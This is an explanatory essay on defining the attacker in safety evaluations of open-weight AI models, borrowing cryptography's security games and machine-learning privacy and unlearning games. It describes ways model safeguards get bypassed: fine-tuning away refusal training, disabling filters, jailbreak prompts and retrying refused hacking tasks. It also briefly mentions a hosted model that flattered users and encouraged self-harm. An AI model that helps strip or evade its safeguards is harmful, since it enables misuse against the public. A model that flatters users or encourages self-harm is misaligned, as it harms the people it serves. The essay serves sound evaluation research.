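# Defining attacker capabilities in safety evaluations of open-weight AI models

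## Open-weight release and why the attacker must be specified

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers and outside testers run safety evaluations on such models, ideally before release. The testers pose as someone who wants help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and record how much the model helps them.

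What safety testers find depends heavily on what they allow themselves to do. A tester who only types questions may conclude that a model is safe, while another who retrains it first finds that it will answer almost anything. Yet many evaluations leave the attacker vague. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) complains that assumptions about the attacker are routinely "implicit, inconsistently specified, or ungrounded". This is a minor problem for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it can make a test of a downloadable model irrelevant to the decision the developer has to make.

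### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a very long calculation that turns input text into output text. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs become useful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it without paying for the training again.

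Most people who use a model never have its weight files. They type into a chatbot, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), and the company runs the model on its own machines and returns text. Some companies also let customers retrain a model through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the company does the training and keeps the new weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have broken safeguards this way too. However, the company sees the examples and can refuse to train on them.

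Someone who downloads a model's weights can run or alter the model on their own machine without anyone's permission. This is true even if the model is not "open source", a term that usually also covers the training code and data and a permissive licence.

Some of a model's safeguards are built into its weights, mainly through refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Others are separate programs, such as filters that scan the user's request or the model's answer and block whatever looks dangerous.

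Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on extra data. A law firm might do it to get better first drafts of contracts. Developers also use it to train models to refuse some requests, and other people can use it to remove those refusals. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act in several steps. With a scaffold, a model can run a command on a computer, read the result and try something else. Without one, it can explain how a break-in works, but a person has to carry it out.

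### What the developer gives up

People publish weights for good reasons. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, researchers can study a model's internals, and speakers of languages that big companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. But each of these uses requires the developer to give up control of the weights.

A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit how fast they send requests, cut off abusive users, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over every downloaded copy.

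External filters are the easiest safeguards to remove because they are separate programs, which the person running the weights can choose not to start. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside a model, and the UK AI Security Institute's guide *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says this has some value because the filters protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. The guide also says that such safeguards can be "trivially disabled" by anyone more sophisticated.

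Once the weights are released, the developer also loses the ability to monitor how downloaded copies are used. Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's servers, where staff can look for patterns of abuse and check who the customer is. A downloaded model runs on a machine the user owns or rents, so the developer never sees the requests.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it remains after the download, but the user can also change the weights. Casper and colleagues hold that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. If that is right, a developer cannot make a safeguard permanent. It can only make removal laborious, so the useful thing to measure is how much effort removal takes.

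Finally, nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from a single website when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual misusers, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies.

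The Chinese company Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to its open-weight model GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. At that stage, Z.ai could still have withheld the weights. It published them in full after finishing its safety evaluations, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which Z.ai helped to write. In late September, researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, announced that simple techniques had bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The maker of a hosted model could patch it in response, but if Z.ai publishes a better version, people who prefer the old one can keep it.

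### Two reports with the same number

Suppose two laboratories each publish a safety report stating that "the model refused 99% of harmful requests". Testers at the first laboratory typed in 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests, and the model refused 990. Testers at the second fine-tuned their model's weights on a few hundred harmful requests paired with helpful answers, then gave the same 1,000 requests to the altered model, which also refused 990.

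Nobody can rank the two models on this evidence, because the two percentages measure resistance to different attacks. Retraining might have left the first model's refusal rate intact or cut it to 2%, but its testers didn't try it. The second model might give in to a cleverly worded prompt, which its testers never tried.

If the first laboratory plans to keep its model behind a text-only interface, its report covers the right attacker, though the testers should have tried more adversarial prompts. If it plans to publish the weights, the report covers the wrong attacker, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, as the second laboratory's testers did. A good score therefore cannot count in favour of publication, although a bad score would still have counted against it, since anyone who can retrain a model can also prompt it.

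Most people who download an open-weight model will probably never retrain it, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But the developer cannot choose who downloads the model, and anyone who removes the safeguards can share the modified model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

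The second report is also open to doubt. A score of 99% after retraining may mean that the safeguard is sturdy, or that the testers attacked it weakly, with too few examples or badly chosen training settings. Past results suggest that a weak attack is the more likely explanation. Casper and colleagues examined defences that developers add by further training and found that, when people other than the inventors attacked them, even the best had withstood only several hundred steps (rounds of adjusting the weights) of hostile fine-tuning. The second report addresses a question that matters for publication, but readers cannot judge its answer without knowing what the retraining consisted of.

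The same difficulty arises in real reports. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the Z.ai model above. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it continued to refuse when the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. CAISI did not test any version of the model with its refusal training removed. It discloses this and calls the results a "lower bound" because they measure misuse through prompting alone. Someone who saw only the refusal rate would not know that the tests had this limit.

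Such a lower bound can be far below the true value. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares the dangerous capabilities of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, from Meta and Alibaba, before and after removing their safeguards. Tests with the safeguards intact understated the risk of release, and the gap grew with model size. Fine-tuning the models to stop refusing sometimes made their answers worse, so testers need to check how capable the altered model is as well as whether it still refuses.

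There is little dispute that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, a requirement stated in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Developers have lagged in practice. When Casper and colleagues surveyed technical reports, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running such a test before release.

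### Goal, access and resources

People in the field usually call a description of the attacker a "threat model". The term tends to lump together the attacker's goal, what they can access or modify, and the resources they have. Changing any one of these alone can change an evaluation's result.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. In the invented reports, success meant getting an answer to a harmful request. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) inside a scaffold, with no openly malicious wording. The model refused none of them. Its refusal training was the same, and the attacker still only sent it text and connected it to tools. An attacker with this access will mostly fail to get a plainly criminal question answered, but will meet no refusal when asking for help with an exploit if the request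 doesn't mention a crime.

Access is what the attacker is allowed to do to the model. Some attackers can only send text. Others can run the weights and control how the model generates its output, but without changing the weights. Others can fine-tune the weights or edit them directly. Access also includes whether the attacker can put the model in a scaffold. A tester can list these permissions before starting.

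The attacker's resources, meaning computing power, data, money, skill and time, determine how far they can take those permissions. Even a few extra attempts can matter. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, and that the institute's testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Testers limited to one attempt per task would have counted those refusals as successes for the safeguard. The choice of unit also matters, because measuring fine-tuning in steps can make an attack look harder than it is. Casper and colleagues observe that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether obtaining the training data is harder.

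Existing descriptions of attackers often tie access and resources together. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use an open-weight model into four types. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and do not modify weights; skilled developers fine-tune with public tools on a single machine; professional teams can do full fine-tuning and build agents; well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's own. This is a sensible description of potential users but an awkward test specification, because each step up brings more access and more resources at once. If a safeguard fails against the professional team, the developer cannot tell from the result whether the fine-tuning, the scaffold or the extra staff was responsible. Access and resources also do not always go together in practice. As Tse and colleagues recognise, a professional team can strip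 the safeguards and republish the model, giving ordinary users an unsafe version that takes no skill to obtain.

Zhang instead breaks the attacker into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Nearly all of these concern resources. They describe an attacker's strength fairly exactly, but two testers could agree on all six and still disagree about whether to retrain the model. Whatever attributes are listed, evaluators should follow Zhang's proposal to fix their assumptions about the attacker before they run the test, so that they cannot choose a convenient attacker once the results are in. Medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial for much the same reason.

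At present each evaluator makes these choices separately. Developers test their own models and sometimes a rival's, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Government institutes also test models, occasionally before the weights are released. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, and the Chinese developer Moonshot was due to publish that model's weights by July 27. Independent researchers build tools and attack other people's safeguards. Whoever decides on a release has to work with results for different kinds of attackers, some only partly described. That person needs to know which decisions each result can support once the attacker's goal, access and resources are specified. Cryptographers have long dealt with a similar problem, which they solved by including the attacker's powers in the definition of security.

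## How cryptography states what an attacker can do

Cryptographers began specifying the attacker in their definitions of security after useless schemes satisfied looser definitions. Goldreich (2006) describes two of the looser definitions in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. One required that nobody could work out the secret key, even from many examples of messages and their encrypted versions. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted meets this requirement, because its output contains no information about the key. The other required that nobody could recover the whole message from its encrypted form. A scheme can meet this requirement by encrypting only the second half of each message.

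Cryptographers usually state what an attacker can do by defining a security game, a contest with precise rules in which an adversary with listed powers tries to meet a stated winning condition. The other party, the challenger, runs the encryption scheme honestly and answers the requests that the rules permit. Researchers have since written such games for machine learning, and they can write one for a model release, but the games are easiest to understand in encryption.

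### The game, step by step

An encryption scheme uses keys to turn a message into a ciphertext and back. In symmetric encryption, both steps use the same secret key. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a private key for decrypting.

The standard game tests whether an adversary can tell the encryptions of two messages apart:

1. The challenger generates the keys at random. If the scheme is a public-key one, the adversary receives the public key.
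2. The adversary experiments, using whatever oracles the rules allow. An oracle is an interface that lets the adversary use a capability without further access. An encryption oracle, for instance, takes a message and returns its ciphertext but never reveals the key.
3. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and gives both to the challenger.
4. The challenger flips a coin to set a hidden bit b to 0 or 1, encrypts the message m_b, and returns the result. This is the challenge ciphertext.
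5. The adversary may query the oracles again, if the rules allow it.
6. The adversary guesses b, and wins if the guess is right.

The two messages must have equal length because encryption does not try to hide a message's length. Apart from that, the adversary can pick any pair, which makes the game very demanding for an encryption scheme. The scheme that encrypts only half of each message loses because the adversary can submit two messages whose unencrypted first halves differ and see from the ciphertext which one was encrypted.

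Someone who guesses at random wins half the time, so the winning rate alone is a misleading score. Cryptographers rescale it:

advantage = 2·Pr[correct guess] − 1

Random guessing has advantage 0, an adversary that is right 75% of the time has advantage 0.5, and one that is always right has advantage 1. The advantage also equals the probability that the adversary answers "1" when b is 1 minus the probability that it answers "1" when b is 0.

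Throughout the game, the adversary knows exactly how the scheme works and lacks only the secret key and the results of the challenger's random choices. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of it. Designs leak sooner or later, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing a design. Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues (2017) make the same assumption in *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks*, which uses games to analyse defences that randomise a program's memory. Their attacker knows the program but not the random value protecting it. A developer who publishes a model's weights reveals more than Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, because the model contains no key that stays secret.

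### Three lists of powers

The rules in steps 2 and 5 determine what kind of attacker the game describes. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) sets out three versions, which differ only in when the attacker can have ciphertexts decrypted.

| Attack | Before the challenge ciphertext | After the challenge ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
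| Chosen-plaintext (CPA) | Encrypt anything | Encrypt anything |
| Non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext (CCA1) | Encrypt or decrypt anything | Encrypt anything |
| Adaptive chosen-ciphertext (CCA2) | Encrypt or decrypt anything | Encrypt anything; decrypt anything except the challenge ciphertext |

Anyone with the public key can encrypt messages in public-key encryption, but for symmetric encryption the rules have to include an encryption oracle. The decryption oracle in CCA1 and CCA2 returns the message inside a ciphertext, or an error symbol if the ciphertext is invalid. CCA1 is also called a "lunchtime attack". The attacker is like an intruder who uses a colleague's decryption machine over lunch and has lost access by the time the interesting message arrives.

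In *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Phan and Pointcheval (2004) found that no number of decryption queries after the challenge can replace a single query before it, and that the reverse also holds. A CCA1 adversary therefore can't make up for its early cut-off by making more queries beforehand. A description of the attacker has to state when each power is available as well as how often.

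CCA2 forbids the adversary only from having the challenge ciphertext decrypted. Without this rule, the adversary could trivially beat every possible scheme, and the game would no longer distinguish good schemes from bad ones. Bellare and colleagues admit that the rule looks artificial if taken literally, because a real attacker who could decrypt other ciphertexts would be unlikely to leave out the one that matters. But they say a very similar situation does arise when two computers use encryption to agree on a temporary key.

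A win is trivial if the same attack would work against any scheme. The rules allow an attacker to ask for the encryption of m₀ and compare it with the challenge ciphertext, because a well-designed scheme can withstand this attack.

### Two ciphers that lose

That comparison defeats any deterministic cipher, one that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext under a given key. The adversary queries the encryption oracle for the ciphertext of m₀, then submits m₀ and m₁ as its pair. If the challenge ciphertext matches the one it already has, it answers 0, and otherwise it answers 1. Two different messages must have different ciphertexts for the receiver to decrypt them correctly, so the adversary is always right and has an advantage of 1 with one oracle query.

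*Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, gives a practical example. If an election system encrypted votes deterministically, anyone could encrypt each candidate's name with the public key and look for matches among the ballots. This attack would work however strong the cipher's mathematics was. Mixing fresh randomness into every encryption prevents it by making two votes for the same candidate look different.

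To encrypt a message with a keystream cipher, the sender picks a random number r and feeds it with the secret key into a generator, which produces a string of random-looking bits called the keystream. The sender combines the keystream with the message by XOR, which flips each message bit where the keystream has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The ciphertext consists of r and the combined string. The receiver uses r and the secret key to generate the same keystream and flips the same bits back.

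This cipher is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks if the generator is good and r does not repeat, but it is not secure under CCA2. Suppose the adversary submits 0000 and 1111, the hidden bit is 1, and the keystream is 1011. The challenge ciphertext is then r together with 0100. The adversary flips the first bit of 0100 and asks for the decryption of r with 1100. The rules allow this because the altered ciphertext is not the challenge. The oracle returns 0111, whereas it would have returned 1000 if the challenger had encrypted 0000. One query therefore always reveals the hidden bit, so the advantage is again 1.

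The same cipher is secure under CCA1. An adversary that can decrypt only before the challenge learns keystreams for values of r it picked, and these are useless unless the challenger later happens to pick one of them. The cipher is therefore secure or completely broken depending on whether the attacker keeps its decryption oracle after the challenge.

### Which results carry over

A system that is secure against an attacker with more powers is also secure against one with fewer, since the stronger attacker can leave a power unused. Attackers with different powers or different goals are harder to compare. Bellare and colleagues worked out every relation among six notions of security, each of which pairs one of the three attacks with one of two goals.

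One goal is to tell two encrypted messages apart, as in the game above. The other, called malleability, is to turn a ciphertext into a different one whose message has a known relation to the original, without necessarily learning either message. The adversary did this to the keystream cipher by flipping a bit. A thief who knows where the amount appears in an encrypted payment order could change it the same way. Copying the ciphertext does not count, for the same reason that decrypting the challenge does not.

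For any given attack, a scheme that resists alteration also keeps messages indistinguishable. The reverse fails for the weaker attacks, which Bellare and colleagues proved by constructing a counterexample. They start with any scheme whose ciphertexts are indistinguishable under CCA1 and modify it to encrypt each message twice, once as it is and once with every bit flipped. The new scheme puts the two ciphertexts side by side, and the receiver decrypts only the first. An attacker can swap the two halves to get a valid ciphertext for the flipped message, without using a decryption oracle. The modified scheme still hides which message the sender encrypted, even from an attacker with CCA1 powers.

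Bellare and colleagues also built a scheme that resists alteration by a chosen-plaintext attacker but fails to hide messages from a CCA1 attacker. A scheme can therefore have either property without the other. The two goals are equivalent only under CCA2. A CCA2 attacker can decrypt almost any ciphertext after seeing the challenge, including one it made by altering the challenge, as happened with the keystream cipher. Producing a related ciphertext therefore lets it learn about the message. Indistinguishability under CCA2 implies all five other notions, and Bellare and colleagues recommended it as the standard meaning of chosen-ciphertext security.

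### What a missing power costs

In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that a chosen-ciphertext attack could succeed even if the attacker received far less information than the decrypted contents of messages. For years, many people had regarded these attacks as a theoretical worry, because hardly any service decrypts strangers' messages and sends back the contents.

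The standard, PKCS #1, specified how to prepare data for RSA, a public-key cipher. The sender put the data at the end of a block that began with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by random filler and a zero byte. SSL 3.0, the protocol that then protected web connections, used this format. A browser encrypted a random secret with the server's public key, and the server decrypted it. If the result did not have the right format, the server returned an error message.

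That error message is an oracle that returns one bit per query. Bleichenbacher's attacker has recorded someone else's ciphertext c and wants the message m inside it. With RSA, anyone can turn c into a ciphertext for m multiplied by a number s of their choice (with the result reduced modulo n, a number in the public key). The attacker tries different values of s and sends each altered ciphertext to the server. Most attempts produce an error. When one does not, the attacker knows that the product begins with 00 02, which places it between 2B and 3B, where B is a known power of two. Each success rules out some of the remaining candidates for m, usually about half, and the attacker uses the remaining candidates to choose the next s, until only one is left.

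Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would need about 2²⁰ (a million) queries. In tests against his own oracle, it took between 300,000 and two million. A colleague, Hal Finney, checked how three SSL servers handled errors. One leaked nothing. Another checked only the format, and the third made more checks but sent different alerts for different failures, which gave the attacker the same information.

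The attack worked by submitting ciphertexts to the server and learning from its error messages whether they were valid, without solving the mathematical problem underlying RSA or recovering the server's private key. An analysis of chosen-plaintext attackers would miss it, because those attackers never submit ciphertexts. The CCA2 game would have covered it even if the designers had not foreseen the error messages, because an adversary with a full decryption oracle can see whether a ciphertext is valid. Giving the adversary more power than any real attacker seems likely to have is an easy way to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

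The CCA2 game gives the attacker generous powers, but it does not cover everything a real attacker can do. The next version of PKCS #1 adopted a scheme designed to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) recount in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that James Manger found an attack on that scheme too, in 2001. It worked when a server revealed, through its error messages or response time, why it had rejected a ciphertext. The CCA2 oracle has only one error symbol, so the game does not account for an attacker who can learn the reason for a rejection.

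### Reductions and limits on resources

A single winning adversary breaks a scheme, so showing that a scheme is secure means ruling out every adversary with the listed powers, including ones that nobody has invented. Because testing cannot do that, cryptographers use a proof by reduction, which shows that anyone who could win the game could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard.

The keystream cipher gives a short example. Suppose an adversary A wins the CPA game with advantage ε. A cryptographer can use A to build a program B that distinguishes the cipher's generator from a source of truly random bits. B receives a box containing one or the other and plays the challenger for A, using the box's output as keystreams for encryption. If A guesses the hidden bit, B answers "generator", and otherwise it answers "random". With truly random keystreams, the ciphertext contains no information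 about the message, so A is right half the time. With the generator, A is right with probability (1 + ε)/2. B is therefore more likely to answer "generator" when the box contains the generator than when it contains the random source, and the difference is ε/2. If no practical program can tell the generator from random bits, no practical adversary can do well against the cipher.

This argument assumes that r never repeats. If r is n bits long and the adversary sees q ciphertexts besides the challenge, the chance that one of them shares the challenge's r is at most q/2ⁿ. For one-block messages, the full result is:

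ε ≤ 2·(B's margin) + q/2ⁿ

There are two ways to read such a formula. In the asymptotic reading, n is a security parameter that the designer can increase. A scheme counts as secure if every adversary whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial. The term q/2ⁿ is negligible in this sense, so the cipher counts as secure. But a user with a 32-bit r can't learn from this whether 32 bits is enough.

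In the concrete reading, a claim has the form "no adversary that runs for time t and makes q queries has an advantage above ε", with numbers for t, q and ε. For example, with a 32-bit r, an adversary that sees a million ciphertexts gains at most 0.02% from repeats, while one that sees a billion may gain up to 23%. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) showed in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* that definitions an asymptotic analysis treats as equivalent can differ in strength once one counts the resources. Published model weights are fixed and have no security parameter to increase, so only the concrete form can apply to them.

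Damgård's *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* explains that the efficiency of the reduction matters too. Suppose the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve. If the reduction turns an attack taking time T into a solution taking about the same time, an attack also needs about 2⁸⁰ steps. If the solution takes time T² instead, the proof guarantees only that an attack needs about 2⁴⁰ steps, roughly a trillion, which an ordinary computer can perform quickly. The scheme may well be stronger than the proof shows.

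### The dispute over proofs

*Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, started a long dispute by arguing that the theorem-and-proof style often confuses and misleads people when applied to real systems. Their 2019 survey has better examples. They accept that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole categories of attack, but they object to the certainty that the word "proof" suggests to people who never read the assumptions.

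The history of SSL and its successor, TLS, shows that a security proof can leave out details that attackers exploit. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that these protocols combined encryption with a check for tampering in a secure way, and told users that current implementations were safe. The proof left out the filler bytes that real implementations added to messages. In 2003 other researchers used those bytes to recover parts of messages, by timing a server's responses to tell whether it had rejected a ciphertext for bad filler or for failing the tampering check. A revised protocol in 2006 removed most of the timing difference. In 2011 another team proved the revised version secure, provided that all failures look alike from outside. Two years later, researchers exploited the small timing difference that remained.

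The error can also be in the description of the system rather than in the list of the attacker's powers. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for the method by which two Bluetooth devices agree on a key. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, then check that nobody has interfered. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object that the check covered in full, but real devices checked only one coordinate. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could replace the other coordinate with zero and, a quarter of the time, leave both devices with a key the attacker knew.

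In a scathing reply to the 2007 paper, Goldreich argues that such failures come from inadequate definitions and that the proofs are not to blame. He says intuition is least reliable where an adversary is involved, because the adversary looks for whatever the designer did not imagine. He notes that unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks also once seemed contrived. Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, is milder. He agrees that the critics raised some valid points but rejects their conclusions.

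Damgård agrees that a proof holds only within a model of what the adversary can do, but argues that even an inefficient reduction is worth having. For example, a reduction tying the security of PKCS #1 to the RSA problem would have ruled out Bleichenbacher's attack, which worked without solving that problem. This is true only if the reduction covers an adversary that can submit ciphertexts. A valid proof for the chosen-plaintext (CPA) game, where the adversary cannot submit ciphertexts for decryption, would not have ruled out the attack.

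The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since both hold that a proof is worth no more than its model of the attacker. The history of TLS supports the critics' warning about overconfidence, but it also shows the value of writing assumptions down. The 2011 team, unlike Krawczyk in his assurance to users, warned that their result might not hold if failures were distinguishable, so anyone who read their paper knew where to look for an attack.

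### What works without a proof

Refusal training in a language model does not rest on any well-studied hard problem, so an evaluator cannot prove it secure by reduction to one. The evaluator can still use the rest of cryptography's game-based approach.

A list of attacker powers is useful because other people can check it against real systems. Anyone who had compared the CPA list with a working SSL server would have seen that strangers could send the server ciphertexts and observe its response, which the list did not include.

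Cryptographers must fix the winning condition before the game starts, including which trivial wins do not count. In the encryption game, the adversary wins if its guess matches the hidden bit, so nobody can dispute the result afterwards. Success is harder to define when the adversary wants a model's help with a cyberattack.

An evaluator can estimate advantage by running the game repeatedly. An adversary that guesses correctly in 870 of 1,000 rounds has an estimated advantage of 0.74. Other games may use a baseline other than a coin flip, but they still need one, because without it a high score may reflect only what the adversary could have done anyway. The estimate applies only to the adversary that played, and a better one with the same powers might score higher. In cryptography, a reduction gives an upper bound on that score. Without a reduction, an evaluator has only a lower bound, set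 by the best attack tried so far.

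## Security games already written for machine learning

Machine-learning researchers first used security games from cryptography to study privacy, where the adversary has something definite to guess. They have since written similar definitions for models meant to forget data, for attacks on language models in general, and for models that an attacker retrains. Each definition lists what the adversary may do and what counts as winning, so readers can check whether it covers someone who downloads a model's weights.

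### Guessing what a model learned from

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with an infectious disease, and someone works out that a neighbour's record was in the training data. That person now knows the neighbour was infected. Researchers call this attack membership inference. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), collected the games that researchers had written for this and related attacks and put them into one format. A game has a training algorithm T, a distribution of data D, a dataset size n and an adversary A. The basic version has four steps:

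1. The challenger draws a training set S of n records from D.
2. It flips a coin b. If b = 0, it picks a record z from S. If b = 1, it draws a fresh z from D.
3. It trains a model on S, which gives the weights θ.
4. The adversary receives T, D, n, θ and z, and guesses b.

This adversary has "white-box" access, meaning it holds the weights. In a "black-box" version, it can only query an oracle for the model's output on any input, and the challenger can limit the number of queries. The game measures the risk to an average person if the challenger draws z at random, and the risk to the most exposed person if the adversary picks z.

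Salem and colleagues define advantage for any baseline, which makes their formula more general than the coin-flip version used for encryption:

Adv = (Pr[A guesses correctly] − G) / (1 − G)

G is the success rate of someone who guesses from prior knowledge, without using the model. If 90% of patients share an attribute, an attacker who guesses it correctly 92% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2. When the attacker is guessing a fair coin flip, G is ½ and the formula becomes the usual 2·Pr − 1.

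A small change to the rules can invalidate the measurement. In one published variant, the challenger draws outsiders only from records that are not in S. Suppose a single record makes up half of D. Any sizable training set almost certainly contains it, so it almost never appears as an outsider. An adversary that ignores the model and answers "member" when it sees that record, and "non-member" otherwise, is right about 75% of the time. That score would suggest a serious leak even if the model leaked nothing.

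Because the games share a format, researchers can also prove how attacks relate. In a stricter game than membership inference, the adversary chooses all but one record in the training set, offers two candidates for the last one, and guesses which the challenger used. Anyone who can win the membership game can win this one with the same advantage, so a training method that withstands the stricter game also withstands membership inference.

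Resisting membership inference does not guarantee resisting reconstruction, where the adversary tries to reproduce a training record, even though an adversary who can rebuild a record would seem able to tell that it was in the training set. The guarantee fails because the reconstruction adversary in the standard games already knows every training record but one, while the membership adversary knows only the data distribution. When Salem and colleagues gave the membership adversary the same knowledge, they could prove a link between the two. Evaluators of open-weight models can make the same mistake by testing an easy-looking goal with weak access and assuming that the result covers a harder goal with strong access.

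The white-box games describe a downloader's access well. The adversary holds θ and only its final guess counts, so it may fine-tune, edit or take apart its copy before guessing. Most of the games also set no limit on computing power. But they define security as protecting the training data, so a model that leaks nothing about anyone's records could still explain how to culture a pathogen.

### Guessing what a model has forgotten

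Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses what it learned from particular data, for instance because a person has asked a company to delete their records. Retraining from scratch without the data is sure to work but takes a lot of compute, so researchers have invented many approximations that take less. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) defines a game for comparing these approximations.

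The challenger splits a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size. It trains a model on the retain and forget sets together, then applies the unlearning method to the forget set. The adversary receives the resulting model and an oracle that supplies examples. A hidden bit determines whether these all come from the forget set or all from the test set, which was not used in training. The adversary has to identify which set they come from. If the unlearning worked perfectly, the adversary cannot tell the two sets apart.

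Earlier evaluations reported only how accurate a membership attack was against the unlearned model, but that accuracy also depends on the attack's own biases. For example, an attack on an image classifier might call every picture of a cat "forgotten", whatever the model does. If 70 of the 100 pictures in the forget set are cats and 30 of the 100 in the test set are, the attack is 70% accurate against any model, so even retraining without the forget set, which is the best possible method, would score badly.

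Tu and colleagues instead take the rate at which the adversary answers "1" on forgotten data, subtract the rate at which it answers "1" on unseen data, and average the difference over every possible split before taking the absolute value. In the cat example, the difference is 0.4 for one split and −0.4 when the two sets are swapped, so the average is zero. Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero against retraining. Computing every split is impossible in practice, but using one split and its swapped version preserves this property. Two random splits don't guarantee it, because if they overlap, someone can build into the test an adversary that has an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

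Tu and colleagues score an unlearning method as 1 minus the highest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve. Nobody can search all adversaries, so they tested a handful of published attacks. On a standard set of small images, retraining scored 0.993, close to the ideal of 1. A model with no unlearning still scored 0.587, which they attribute partly to the weakness of current attacks. The measured score therefore overstates how well a method unlearns.

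The useful idea here for an open release is calibration, which means choosing a measure on which the ideal defence scores zero. But this game uses the wrong ideal for an open release, because it measures what traces of the material remain in the model and does not test whether an attacker can teach the material again. A model retrained without any virology papers would have a perfect score, even though an attacker could then fine-tune it on virology papers.

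### A game with four flags

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, propose a single game for many kinds of attack on language models and the agents built from them. They describe an AI system by two procedures. LEARN builds the model in r rounds, each with its own batch of data. INFER takes a prompt, a context (such as system instructions or a web page the model has fetched) and the model, and returns a result. A set called ATK contains flags for what the adversary may do:

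| Flag | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|
| `see_model` | Read the model after a given round of training |
| `inject_learn` | Replace the training data in a given round |
| `inject_infer` | Supply the context for the final test |
| `black_box` | Query the finished model before the final test |

The adversary always chooses the final prompt. The challenger runs INFER on it, and a predicate (a yes-or-no test), φ(prompt, context, result), returns 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it is not. The adversary wins if φ returns 0, unless a second predicate, ψ, applied to the record of the game, classifies the win as trivial. For example, an adversary that controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly, then get a wrong answer by asking whether they can. That would work against any system that learns, so ψ excludes it.

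A result is "valid" only if it is correct, useful and harmless. An adversary therefore wins the game whether it tricks the model into getting a sum wrong or extracts instructions for a weapon. The definition allows φ to be split into parts, and an evaluator concerned with misuse would keep only the part about harm.

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them, and Villa and colleagues subtract those failures:

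Adv = Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p)

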